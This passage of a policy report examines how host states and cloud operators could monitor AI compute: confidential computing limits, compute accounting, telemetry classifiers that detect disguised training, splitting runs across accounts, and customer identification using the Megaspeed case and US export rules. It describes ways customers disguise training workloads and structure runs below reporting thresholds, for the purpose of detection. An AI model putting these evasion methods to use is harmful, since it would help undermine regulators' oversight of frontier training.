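The operator can then no longer read the customer's code, data or model. It also loses some indirect evidence of the workload's type and size. Nvidia's GPUs switch off their performance counters, which measure in detail how a program uses the chip, because they could reveal what the program is doing. Remote management tools get only anonymous information about the card's health.

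But the operator still carries out step 1. It has to know which account requested the virtual machine, which GPUs it assigned, and when the rental began and ended. It can also cut off the power or the network at any time, and Nertney and Mandakolathur explicitly exclude such interference from what the system protects against. Attestation doesn't hide the customer from the operator either, since it proves only what hardware and software are running, not who pays for them. A customer that wants to hide its identity has to do so when it opens the account, for instance by using a shell company.

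Confidential computing used to be impractical for large AI jobs, but that is changing. When Nvidia tested inference with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on its B300 GPUs, confidential computing reduced speed by 1% to 7.5%, depending on the number of simultaneous requests and their length. The test didn't include training. On the older Hopper generation, data passing between GPUs over NVLink remained unencrypted even in confidential mode. The Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, encrypts it for up to eight GPUs, still far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Nvidia designed its next system, Vera Rubin, to protect a whole rack of 72 GPUs. A host state should therefore plan for operators being unable to inspect their largest customers' work, and base any reporting rule on the records that confidential computing doesn't hide.

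### Dedicated clusters

Much of this complexity disappears in a dedicated cluster, where the chips stay with one account for the whole contract. The operator may still divide the networks, but every partition belongs to that account. The host could ask the operator once which account has the chips, and would need to ask again only when the contract changed.

An inspector standing in the hall might see a fenced-off area with thousands of identical servers and correctly conclude that one company rents them all, but would still need the operator's records to learn which account it was.

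A dedicated cluster can also contain a second cloud. Nvidia places NICo beneath the programs that schedule jobs, which decide how to divide the work. A tenant that resells computing can run its own control plane on top of the operator's, with its own accounts, virtual machines and private networks. The operator would record one customer using every chip around the clock, even as hundreds of end users came and went. This may be happening at Datasection, which says its largest customer is a cloud provider. If so, the records of who finally used the chips would belong to that customer, and Datasection and the host state might not be able to read them.

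## What the operator can tell about a customer's workload

An operator can work out how much computing a customer could have done, because it knows which chips the customer had and for how long. Finding out what the customer used them for is harder. Heim and colleagues gave the first full account of both problems in 2024, drawing on operators' privacy policies and interviews with six operators, large and small. Research from 2025 and 2026 supports most, but not all, of their conclusions.

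### What operators record

Operators collect data on their customers to send bills, maintain machines and detect fraud. In this table, adapted from Heim and colleagues, each row comes closer to the customer's own work:

| Data | Examples | Does the operator have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes | Almost impossible |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Yes, but usually at the cost of slower work |
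| Server | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some operators do | Yes, but usually at the cost of slower work |
| Workload | Code, training data, settings | Not normally | Unclear |

Billing data is the operator's most reliable information about a customer's workload. A customer might lie about its identity, but it can't use 16,000 GPUs and be billed for 1,000. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that no major operator has published exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage, so they infer from the bills that accurate internal records must exist.

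How much else the operator sees depends on the service. On a bare-metal server, the customer runs all the software, so the operator may struggle to measure how busy each chip is, although it can still measure power and network traffic from outside. The operator sees the most with managed services. The monitoring for a managed inference service from AWS covers how many requests are running or waiting, how long each one takes, and the average time between tokens, the pieces of text a model generates one by one. An operator that runs such a service can easily tell that the work is inference.

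Operators generally promise not to look at a customer's code or data without permission, except when cluster maintenance or the law requires it. An operator therefore can't normally tell what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities. It also has no practical way to watch the model's parameters change in a chip's memory, which would be the most direct sign of training.

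Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing would eventually let customers prove such details without revealing anything else, for example that they ran a particular safety test and got a particular result. Nobody had fully validated this in commercial use in 2024. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have since broken the protection on Nvidia's chips at low cost, using types of attack that Nvidia does not claim to prevent. Such a proof may be worth little if the person under suspicion has physical access to the server.

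### Compute accounting

Heim and colleagues use "compute accounting" to mean estimating how much computing a customer has used. The operator multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the seconds of use and the utilization, which is the share of peak speed that the work achieves. The operator knows the first three from the bill and the chip's specifications, so it has to assume only the utilization.

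Suppose a customer rents 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilization, the total is:

16,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP

The operator probably doesn't know the utilization exactly, but assuming 30% to 50% puts the total between about 4 and 7 × 10^25 operations. Some purposes don't require even that much precision. For example, this customer would pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations if its chips averaged just 7% of their peak speed.

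Numerical precision is a bigger problem. An H100's peak throughput is about twice as high at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and the bill doesn't show which the customer used. The chip's performance counters could show it, but Heim and colleagues note that operators don't usually monitor individual customers that closely and would need to explain the practice in their terms of service.

Heim and colleagues write that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilization. With a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, that many H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so roughly 38,000 would be enough.

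Heim and colleagues call an estimate based on the bill theoretical because it measures how much computing the customer could have done. A customer who reserves chips pays for them even while they sit idle, so the bill can overstate the computing done. An empirical estimate uses measurements such as chip utilization, memory traffic and power draw. It can exclude idle time but can't separate a training run from the customer's other work.

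That other work could be nearly everything. Training a typical language model takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, according to Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. About two of those six are for running the model forwards, which is all that inference requires. The customer with 16,000 H100s could therefore have done any of the following:

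- trained a model with 100 billion parameters on roughly 90 trillion tokens
- used a finished model of that size to process about 280 trillion tokens for its users, or fewer if the chips ran less efficiently during inference
- run 55 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each, all of them far below the European threshold

The bill would be the same in all three cases: 38.4 million chip-hours.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues suggested that a customer who ordered tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network was probably planning a large training run. That is still a reasonable assumption when a contract begins, but it is less helpful later in a long contract like Tencent's reported deal with Oracle, when the chips may have moved on to inference. To tell what the chips are being used for at that point, the operator has to look at the workload while it is running.

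### Recognizing training from the chip's own readings

The differences between training and inference show up in a chip's built-in readings as well as its electricity use. Training includes a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change and takes about twice as much computing as running the model forwards. Chips in a large training run also tend to stay steadily busy and send little data to the internet, whereas the load on an inference service rises and falls with user demand.

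*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether an operator could use these differences. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine standard readings from Nvidia chips once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data entering and leaving the chip through its main connection to the server. Collecting them doesn't noticeably slow the customer's work and reveals none of the customer's code or data.

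They ran 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as something else, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 unrelated to machine learning, such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. (A table in the paper lists only 16 of this last kind.) They repeated many of these on different hardware, for a total of 1,404 runs and about 117 GPU-hours on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. The largest model they trained had 70 billion parameters.

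The classifier is a random forest, which combines the results of 400 decision trees. Each tree sorts a recording using a series of simple tests, such as whether power use is above a certain level. The input is 166 statistics from a short stretch of readings, including averages, how much each reading varies and whether it repeats. The changes over time are essential. In a separate test on an H100, 101 of 286 non-training setups had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training, so a simple rule based on that ratio would have mistaken more than a third of them for training.

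Using 30 seconds of readings, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time about whether a GPU was training. It detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training. Five seconds of readings worked almost as well. When Rahman and Tajdari left one undisguised workload at a time out of the classifier's training data and tested the classifier on it, it still averaged 97.6% accuracy. It also recognized undisguised training on types of GPU it had no data from, with over 99% accuracy on each.

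These are good results, but a 3% false-alarm rate is a problem for an operator with many customers. If it checks 1,000 clusters, ten of which are training, the classifier would probably flag all ten plus about 30 of the others, so three out of four flags would be wrong. In the experiment, 97% of flags were right, partly because more than half of the runs were training. Checking each cluster repeatedly would remove some of the false alarms, but an inference job that resembles training may be flagged every time.

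Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari also invented disguises for training workloads and retrained the classifier to recognize them. It learned to detect every disguise it had examples of. It also detected, on average, more than 90% of training workloads under disguises it had no examples of, but it missed over half of those under the hardest of these. Disguises generally make training slower or more expensive, which matters more to a customer renting 16,000 chips than to one renting eight.

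The experiment's main limitation is its size, since no run used more than eight GPUs, all in one server. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be easier to recognize because the chips have to exchange so much data, and their classifier did detect almost all the disguised training on several GPUs. Their expectation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it holds for thousands of chips. Rahman and Tajdari also tested only Nvidia hardware, while Google and Amazon have designed their own AI chips. They didn't test inference services that answer many users at once, which a hyperscaler would need to distinguish from training.

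Whether the operator can trust the readings also depends on who controls the server. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the operating system underneath. On a bare-metal server the customer controls both, and Monfared and colleagues warn that anyone with enough control of a server can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. The operator would then have to rely on measurements taken outside the server. Power looks like a useful check because, in 13 ordinary workloads on a desktop computer, each one-watt increase in the chip's own reading corresponded to an increase of about 0.97 watts at the wall socket.

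### How this compares with other classifiers

Heim and colleagues were optimistic about classification because of earlier research, including a classifier that was 95% accurate at telling apart AI workloads of ten different designs. But they noted that the earlier researchers had run most of the workloads themselves and used few types of hardware, and that even a 5% error rate could be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Rahman and Tajdari made fewer errors and used more types of hardware, but they ran all the workloads themselves, so their results may not hold for real customers' workloads.

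Other tools measure different things, so their accuracy is hard to compare. *Wave*, a 2026 research project from sept-usc, uses detailed hardware counters to check claims about a model's minimum or maximum size, which could reveal, for example, that a company was serving a smaller model than it had promised. Rahman and Tajdari cite an accuracy of 87% to 93%, but say that collecting the counters makes the work take 13 to 54 times as long. With that slowdown, an operator couldn't run *Wave* continuously on a paying customer's workload.

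Monfared and colleagues assume that neither the server nor the chip can be trusted. In their method, an outside checker regularly sends the chip a new puzzle, such as a large matrix multiplication, and times the answer. A late answer may mean the chip is busy with something else, but Monfared and colleagues present the timings as rough indicators rather than proof. The method can suggest that a supposedly idle chip is working, but not that it is training a model. The puzzles also use computing time and power.

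Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is about as accurate as Gargiulo and Kulp's power probe. It is more practical for an operator watching its customers because it uses built-in readings, so the operator doesn't have to install anything in its servers.

None of these classifiers is reliable enough to decide alone whether a customer has broken a rule. Heim and colleagues propose a process that depends less on their accuracy. The operator first lists the few hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model. It asks customers who want them to declare what they plan to do, then runs a classifier on their work and investigates if the result doesn't match the declaration. Kimpson's monitor applies a similar idea to a single chip. Because the operator has a declaration to check against, a false alarm leads it to question the customer rather than accuse them, which makes a 3% error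 rate much more tolerable.

*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that knowing total training FLOP, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to verify an agreement against secret AI development. These coarse facts are still useful to a host state with the more modest aim of knowing which large models are being trained in its territory.

### Reinforcement learning

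The distinction between training and inference is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, such as mathematics problems. A program scores the attempts, and the training software then changes the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The attempts are inference, because the model generates text as it would for a user, and only the parameter update looks like ordinary training.

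Generating the attempts can take most of the computing. Suppose the model writes eight answers to each problem and the developer trains it on one of them. With the same figures as before, generating the eight answers takes 16 FLOP per parameter for each token of answer length, and training on one takes six. Nearly three quarters of the computing is then inference, although all of it is done to train the model. A developer can also generate the attempts on separate chips, and the operator might then see a large inference service next to a small training job.

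*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classifiers may work less well as training and inference become more alike. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* likewise says a shift to reinforcement learning could make it harder for governments to track who is training frontier models. Rahman and Tajdari do not include reinforcement learning in their categories of training, so an operator can infer little from their 98.2% result about how well their classifier would handle it.

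Compute accounting is unaffected, because it counts all of the customer's chips whatever they are doing. But the operator can't use a classifier to subtract the "inference" from the total and treat the remainder as the size of the training run, because the generated text may have gone back into training rather than to users. To find out, the operator would have to examine where the data went or ask the customer.

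### When the operator trains its own models

Everything so far assumes that the operator has no reason to help the customer hide its work. An operator that is its own customer does have a reason. Heim and colleagues see a similar danger in close partnerships, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI or Amazon's with Anthropic, because both partners gain from rapid progress and might collude on false reports.

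A better classifier would not solve this, because the operator could replay readings from permitted work while the chips did something else. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the classifier could not detect the substitution. Rahman and Tajdari say their method would need three safeguards against a dishonest operator: a tamper-proof way to read the counters, a hardware signature on every reading, and proof that the monitoring software is genuine. Nvidia's H100 has no tamper-proof log of its own use, according to Monfared and colleagues.

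A host state can still estimate an upper limit on a site's computation from other evidence, such as import records. If those records show that the site has 16,000 H100s, the chips can't have performed more than about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision in 100 days, whatever the operator reports. Within that limit, outside checks would require inspections or methods like the one Kimpson and colleagues proposed for detecting training from a whole site's power use.

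### One training run in several places

A customer can also make a training run look smaller by splitting it across accounts. The accounts can take turns, each continuing to train the model where the previous one stopped, or they can train copies of the model at the same time and regularly combine what the copies have learned. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid having it reported.

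If six accounts equally share the earlier run of 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, each uses about 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the European threshold. If the accounts take turns, the operator can still notice their speed, because each uses 16,000 chips at once, enough to pass the threshold in 18 days at 40% utilization. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that operators estimate FLOP per second as well as total FLOP. But if the six accounts work at the same time, each uses only about 2,700 chips, and neither its speed nor its total FLOP stands out.

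Seferis and Fist propose a way to find both kinds of division in operators' records:

1. The operator flags any job with a high total FLOP, a high speed or a fast network between its servers. The limit for the total is far below the legal threshold, for example 10^24 FLOP if the law says 10^26.
2. For each customer, the operator or a regulator adds up the flagged jobs that ran one after another.
3. It also adds up flagged jobs that ran at the same time, if they exchanged more than a certain amount of data.
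4. If the combined total passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within a few years, someone inspects the customer.

Seferis and Fist argue that a customer can add fake activity to its work but can't remove the computing that training needs, so a large run will always exceed the limits. Other large workloads would exceed them too, and a company that runs a popular chatbot would trigger false alarms constantly. Seferis and Fist accept this because they expect few customers to be that large. They support the method with hypothetical scenarios and have not tested it on real records.

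It also depends on operators sharing their records with each other or with a regulator. This is manageable if, as Seferis and Fist assume, fewer than ten companies can host frontier training. Heim and colleagues argued similarly that a developer would need more than ten operators to evade a well-chosen threshold, because each generation of models needs about ten times as much computing as the last. But that argument applies to a threshold just above the largest existing models, such as the 10^26 operations in a 2023 US order, since withdrawn. At the European threshold, splitting the run above across six accounts is enough to evade it, and none of the accounts has to be with a hyperscaler. Nscale's 2,304 chips at Glomfjord could complete more than one of the six shares in 90 days.

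Accounts that train one model together have to exchange data, which is the best clue that they belong together. With standard methods, they exchange about as much data as the whole model contains after every training step, which is practical only between neighbouring machines. Newer methods cut this traffic by a factor of about 500. Seferis and Fist think the remaining traffic would still be noticeable in a frontier run, particularly because it would recur at regular intervals. They concede that their method would fail if the parts of a model could train almost independently. The experiments they cite used only four groups of eight chips, but *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) says recent advances could allow frontier-scale training on scattered hardware.

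A customer may split a training run across sites without trying to hide it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes a single company's use of several clusters from training by many independent parties working together, and the first is becoming normal because one site often can't get enough power. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, Microsoft and Google are connecting gigawatt-scale data centres that could train one model together. Heavy traffic between two sites may therefore just mean that the first couldn't get enough electricity for the whole run.

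A host state can underestimate a training run that is split across countries. If only 2,000 of the run's 16,000 chips are in its territory, local records cover 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold, although the whole run is more than five times the threshold. Heim and colleagues consider it relatively easy for a single operator to detect a run across its own data centres, because it has all the records. The host state would therefore need the operator's worldwide figure for the customer rather than its regional figure.

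When work is spread over several operators, or over several accounts with one operator, even complete records may not be enough to attribute it to one customer. Seferis and Fist's method starts with a customer's identity and adds up that customer's jobs. If six accounts belong to six companies with no visible connection, the method produces six totals, all below the threshold, and more accurate measurements of the chips would not link them.

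## Identifying the firm or state behind a cloud account

Finding out whether several companies are one customer requires examining company records, payments and people rather than chips. An operator that signs a large contract will normally have confirmed that the contracting company exists, but someone else may be using the computing power.

The customer name in a cloud operator's files can be accurate without identifying the firm or state behind the account. Large groups often rent through subsidiaries, as ByteDance reportedly does at Glomfjord through Spring (SG). When a reseller holds the account, its customers' names are in its own files, not the operator's. An owner who wants to stay hidden can use a shell company, which has no real business, and an agent may rent capacity for a client whose name it has promised to keep secret. States can also buy through contractors. If a defence contractor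 rents a cluster to train a model for its government, the operator will find a real engineering company with real staff and see nothing unusual.

Withholding a customer's name is often lawful. Datasection won't publicly name its end customer, but it might still tell a regulator with a right to ask. It becomes concealment when someone gives the operator or an authority a false name or purpose, or arranges the ownership so that nobody can trace it. Chinese customers in Southeast Asia often had nothing illegal to hide, because US rules long permitted them to rent chips there, as Thairath Online notes, but they still had commercial and political reasons to be discreet. A host state should ask when a name is missing, and suspect only customers who won't answer or who answer falsely.

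### Megaspeed

The best-documented case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes 110 of the company's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which Reuters reviewed. The deals add up to about US$13.3 billion, although this total includes deposits, loans and overlapping transactions. Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by the Chinese technology group Alibaba, appears repeatedly as a customer.

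Matching figures connect some of the hardware to Apex. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips, and one agreement with Apex covers 2,248 "computing modules". Speedmatrix also ordered 249 modules of Nvidia's newer GB300 type for US$804 million. At about US$3.2 million each, these are probably whole racks of 72 GPUs. Another agreement, listed among the Apex deals, adds 44,820 petaflops of capacity (one petaflop is 10^15 FLOP per second). Split across 249 modules, that is exactly 180 petaflops each, the 16-bit speed of one such rack.

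If these matches are right and each H200 server has the usual eight GPUs, the two deals cover about 36,000 GPUs. At 40% of top speed, the 249 racks alone could pass the European threshold in under a week.

An official could learn from these papers roughly which chips Apex had ordered. The records don't disclose the end users or whether Chinese firms had remote access, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). Alibaba runs its own cloud business, so the users might be its researchers, its customers or both. Reuters couldn't establish which of the deals went ahead.

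It took outsiders a long time to learn even this much. US officials noticed that the volume of chips Megaspeed imported did not match the capacity of its disclosed data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, published by The New York Times in October 2025, drew on site visits in four countries, interviews with more than 30 people, shipment records and business registrations. The reporters found a near-empty office in Singapore, and data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China.

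The evidence linking Megaspeed to Alibaba's money came from company records. In May 2026 Culper Research, a short seller that stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell, alleged that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chips through Apex. Cheong and Liang's *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) confirmed part of the connection. In June 2024, almost two years before Culper's allegation, Speedmatrix had pledged equipment to Apex as security for its obligations under a contract. Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026) reports that Bloomberg found a January 2024 services agreement between Apex and Megaspeed, with a prepayment of up to about US$474 million.

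On 23 November 2026 the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on its Entity List. Suppliers now need a licence to send them American technology, and the department will normally refuse it. The rule cites a significant risk that the companies would divert chips to unauthorised users. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) points out that the rule does not say they had done so. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex erroneous, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Singapore and the United States are still investigating, and nobody has found that Megaspeed broke the rules, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026).

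Establishing whether a state is among the users is harder still. *Alibaba, Megaspeed's backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Alibaba helped found a laboratory with ties to China's military. Alibaba calls the report groundless. Even if the report is accurate, it doesn't show that the military used chips in Malaysia. An official would need Alibaba's records of who used the capacity, which Alibaba keeps outside the host state's reach.

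### Other rentals in Malaysia and Japan

The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives of data, which they planned to use to build AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) says the Malaysian government was checking the report. Carrying the data by hand avoids a very large internet transfer from China, one of the few signs an operator might otherwise have noticed.

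In Japan, too, reporters named Tencent as Datasection's biggest customer. Datasection publishes accounts because it is a listed company. A private company with the same arrangement would give outsiders much less information.

In early 2025, Singapore announced an investigation into suspected fraud in server sales. The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). A minister said at the time that the government did not know whether the servers had stayed in Malaysia or gone on to another country.

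Reporters, a short seller and a tipster did most of the identifying in these cases, and an operator's identity check isn't credited in any of the accounts. These cases aren't a fair measure of such checks, because an operator that turns away a suspicious customer seldom makes the news. A host state also can't rely on journalists to take an interest in its data centres.

### Six checks and how they fail

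A careful operator would start by getting an extract from the company register and confirming the company's name, directors, address and date of incorporation. This catches invented companies and people who borrow a real company's name, but not shell companies, because they are properly registered.

A company's registration date can also mislead. Megaspeed's filings show it began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. Bloomberg instead dates its founding to 2023 and says Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). An official who looked only for recently registered companies would have cleared Megaspeed based on its filings but stopped Apex, which dates from July 2023 and whose owner is easy to find.

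The operator then looks for the beneficial owner by following the shareholders upwards until it reaches a person, a state or a widely held company. Liang (2026) did this for Apex in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. Apex's immediate parent is Cloud Intelligence (Cayman) Holding, and its ultimate parent is Alibaba Group Holding, which is registered in the Cayman Islands and has contractual rights to the profits of the Chinese business. If the operator asked only where the ultimate parent is registered, a truthful answer would not mention China, so the operator also has to ask where the group has its headquarters.

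Ownership checks fail when a nominee holds the shares for someone else, or when several partners each stay below the reporting threshold. Many countries set this at 25%, so five partners with 20% each would avoid it. Owners also change. Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, controlled the company until late 2023, when she transferred it to Swiftdata, another Singapore company. A party can also have considerable power over a company without owning any of it. The Financial Times reported that Speedmatrix, with assets of about 8.8 billion ringgit (US$2.2 billion), had pledged its entire business to Apex, a pledge that a list of Speedmatrix's shareholders would not have shown.

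Payments can reveal the firm behind a cloud account. If a much larger company pays a small company's bills, the operator has reason to ask how the two are related. A shared payer is also good evidence that several accounts belong together and that their usage should be added up. Apex paid about US$4.2 billion in advance to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, according to a person who spoke to Reuters. The same person described such prepayments as common in the industry, so a large one proves little by itself. A customer can also avoid detection by first lending the money to a subsidiary or investing it as capital, so that the subsidiary pays the bill from its own account.

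The location of the people who control an account is evidence about the work rather than the paperwork. Cloud operators can log the internet address of everyone who signs in. If a Singapore company's engineers all sign in from Hangzhou, its real business may be there, or it may just employ engineers there. Someone who wants to hide their location can connect through a rented computer in a third country, so that the log shows that computer's address instead. The engineers who flew to Malaysia would not have needed to do this, because they were in the same country as the chips.

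The operator can ask the customer to declare its end use, meaning what it will do with the chips and for whom. A fruit importer that wants 5,000 GPUs would have to explain why it needs them. A declaration also makes it harder for a customer to claim a misunderstanding later. The operator can compare the declared type of work with its own measurements, but it can't tell from them whether the declared client is the real one. A reseller may also give an honest answer that becomes wrong when it finds a new customer. The services agreement that Bloomberg found between Apex and Megaspeed did not specify its purpose.

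Repeat checks are meant to catch such changes. In June 2025 US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in person, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. But Megaspeed's internal records include the July 2025 order for 249 GB300 modules from Aivres, a Californian server maker. Reuters could not confirm delivery, but the order shows that a customer refused by one supplier can still try another, unless the suppliers share what they know.

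A repeat check also has to identify who is using the chips. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs and verify its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A complete count would help settle whether any chips had gone missing, but it would not show who had been using the ones still in the racks.

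### The US warning signs of May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has published its own list of things to look for. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out 11 warning signs for companies that sell AI chips or servers, whose customers are often cloud operators. They fall into five groups:

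- **History:** the customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the US controls began, or received many more afterwards.
- **Address and appearance:** the customer gives only a home address for a commercial quantity of chips; the stated end user's address is a law firm, virtual office or shipping company; the address matches or resembles that of a company on a US blacklist; or the company has almost no online presence, or an English website that differs suspiciously from its other versions.
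- **Destination:** nobody will say where the chips will finally go or where the customer's parent company is; the recipient is a business, such as a freight forwarder, that has no use for so many; or the purchaser is in a country that needs a licence.
- **Data centre:** the site does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips.
- **Cloud users:** a company that sells IaaS "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China.

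The last is the most relevant to attribution. It includes providers that *cannot* give the assurance, so it still covers a reseller that honestly doesn't know who its customers' customers are. But it is easy to satisfy on paper, because a provider could look at its contract with a Singapore subsidiary and affirm that its user is headquartered in Singapore. Elsewhere in the guidance, BIS partly closes this gap by telling sellers to find out where the ultimate parent is and to get details of the end user if that is a different party.

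BIS also suggests that suppliers visit data centres or send independent auditors, and that they examine more closely any site with 10 megawatts or more for AI servers. Ten megawatts can power about 4,800 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which could exceed the European threshold in roughly four weeks. The 10-megawatt cutoff therefore covers most sites that matter for large training runs.

A warning sign is a reason to make enquiries, but most of the business that shows one may be lawful. When BIS published the list, the rules described in the guidance required a licence to provide chips for training a model for a Chinese company only if the supplier had "knowledge" that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Suppliers could not avoid this requirement by deliberately staying ignorant. The US rule of November 2026 goes further and requires a licence for large data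 centres that serve Chinese companies at all.

Several of BIS's warning signs would have fitted Megaspeed, which had a near-empty office and a customer owned by Alibaba, but they also fit many honest companies. Any business that entered the AI cloud market after 2022 received no advanced chips before then, and a small one may well use a virtual office. BIS gives no figures on how often its signs lead to a real case of diversion, so an operator can't tell how many innocent customers it would have to question to find one involved in diversion.

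### What banking suggests about such checks

Banks have had to identify the people behind companies for decades, and their experience gives some idea of what to expect. The clearest numbers come from *Global Shell Games* (2012), which tested firms that set up companies for other people. Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to form a company, and sent more than 7,400 emails to some 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. International standards call for such firms to identify a company's real owner. Of the firms' replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any identity documents. Reminding the firms of the rules made no difference, but they asked for certified documents much less often when offered extra money to ignore the rules.

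A person with something to hide can also approach several firms. If each firm that replies has a 48% chance of not demanding proper identification, and the firms act independently, someone who receives four replies has a 93% chance of finding at least one that doesn't demand it.

These figures measure whether a firm asks for the owner's identity, not whether it learns it. A firm that asks can still accept a stand-in with a genuine passport. The figures may also miss firms that don't ask in their first email but do so before completing the sale. It is hard to measure how often banks miss the true owner, because nobody can count the owners who stay hidden.

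National authorities do not seem much more reliable. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, reported in 2022 that 52% of countries had the laws and structures needed to identify the owners of companies, but only 9% were doing so effectively.

In some ways, operators of large clusters can identify their customers more easily than banks can. A big bank has millions of customers and must process most of them automatically. Few companies can afford tens of thousands of GPUs, so an operator can visit each one, read its corporate group's accounts and turn down any company whose owner it can't identify. A company that is turned down also has few alternatives, since few operators have that many chips to rent.

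Ownership checks are less useful for cloud accounts than for bank accounts. A bank mainly wants to know who owns a company because the owner can usually get at its money. But someone with no stake in a cloud tenant can still benefit from its computing power. Reporters have traced Apex's ownership to Alibaba, but the users of Apex's chips are still unknown. A bank transfer also normally ends in another account, whose holder a second bank should have checked, but no second institution keeps a record when a reseller's customer signs in, trains a model and downloads it.

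Identifying the customer early also matters more in the cloud than in banking. A bank that becomes suspicious can freeze whatever money is left in the account, but a cloud operator that switches off the chips can't take back a model the customer has already copied to another country.

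## US rules that make cloud operators check their customers

Since 2024, the US government has proposed requiring American operators to identify their customers before any work begins, wherever the data centre is, and has adopted conditions on the American chips that other countries' operators buy. A host state that wants its own reporting rule can borrow from both. But Washington wrote these rules for its own security, so they concentrate on the customers it worries about, and the information goes to US officials.

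### When renting a chip was not an export

US export controls apply to goods, software and technology that leave the country or change hands abroad. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that selling computing capacity over a network fell outside these controls, and it confirmed this in 2014. According to a summary by the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS similarly held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export as long as they could not download it and did not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

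As a result, export licensing depended more on who owned a chip than on who used it. Since November 2023, according to *Enforcement pause has limits*, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed country, even if the company itself is elsewhere. Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, therefore could not buy such chips for a data centre in Malaysia unless the exporter had a licence. But another company could buy them and rent them to Apex, and under the 2009 opinion the rental itself needed no licence.

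BIS repeated in May 2026 that the 2023 requirement was still in force. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) advises exporters to trace their customers' ultimate beneficial owners, but says that genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had. For most of the time that Chinese companies were renting chips in Southeast Asia, US law therefore gave sellers much more reason to ask who owned a data centre than who its tenants were.

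### The 2024 proposal

The Commerce Department tried to regulate the rental itself in January 2024. Its draft, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would require every American seller of IaaS to run a written identification programme for foreign customers. Before opening an account, the operator would have to collect:

- the customer's name, address and country of incorporation
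- the places from which it will use the service
- the names of its beneficial owners
- its means and source of payment
- an email address and a telephone number

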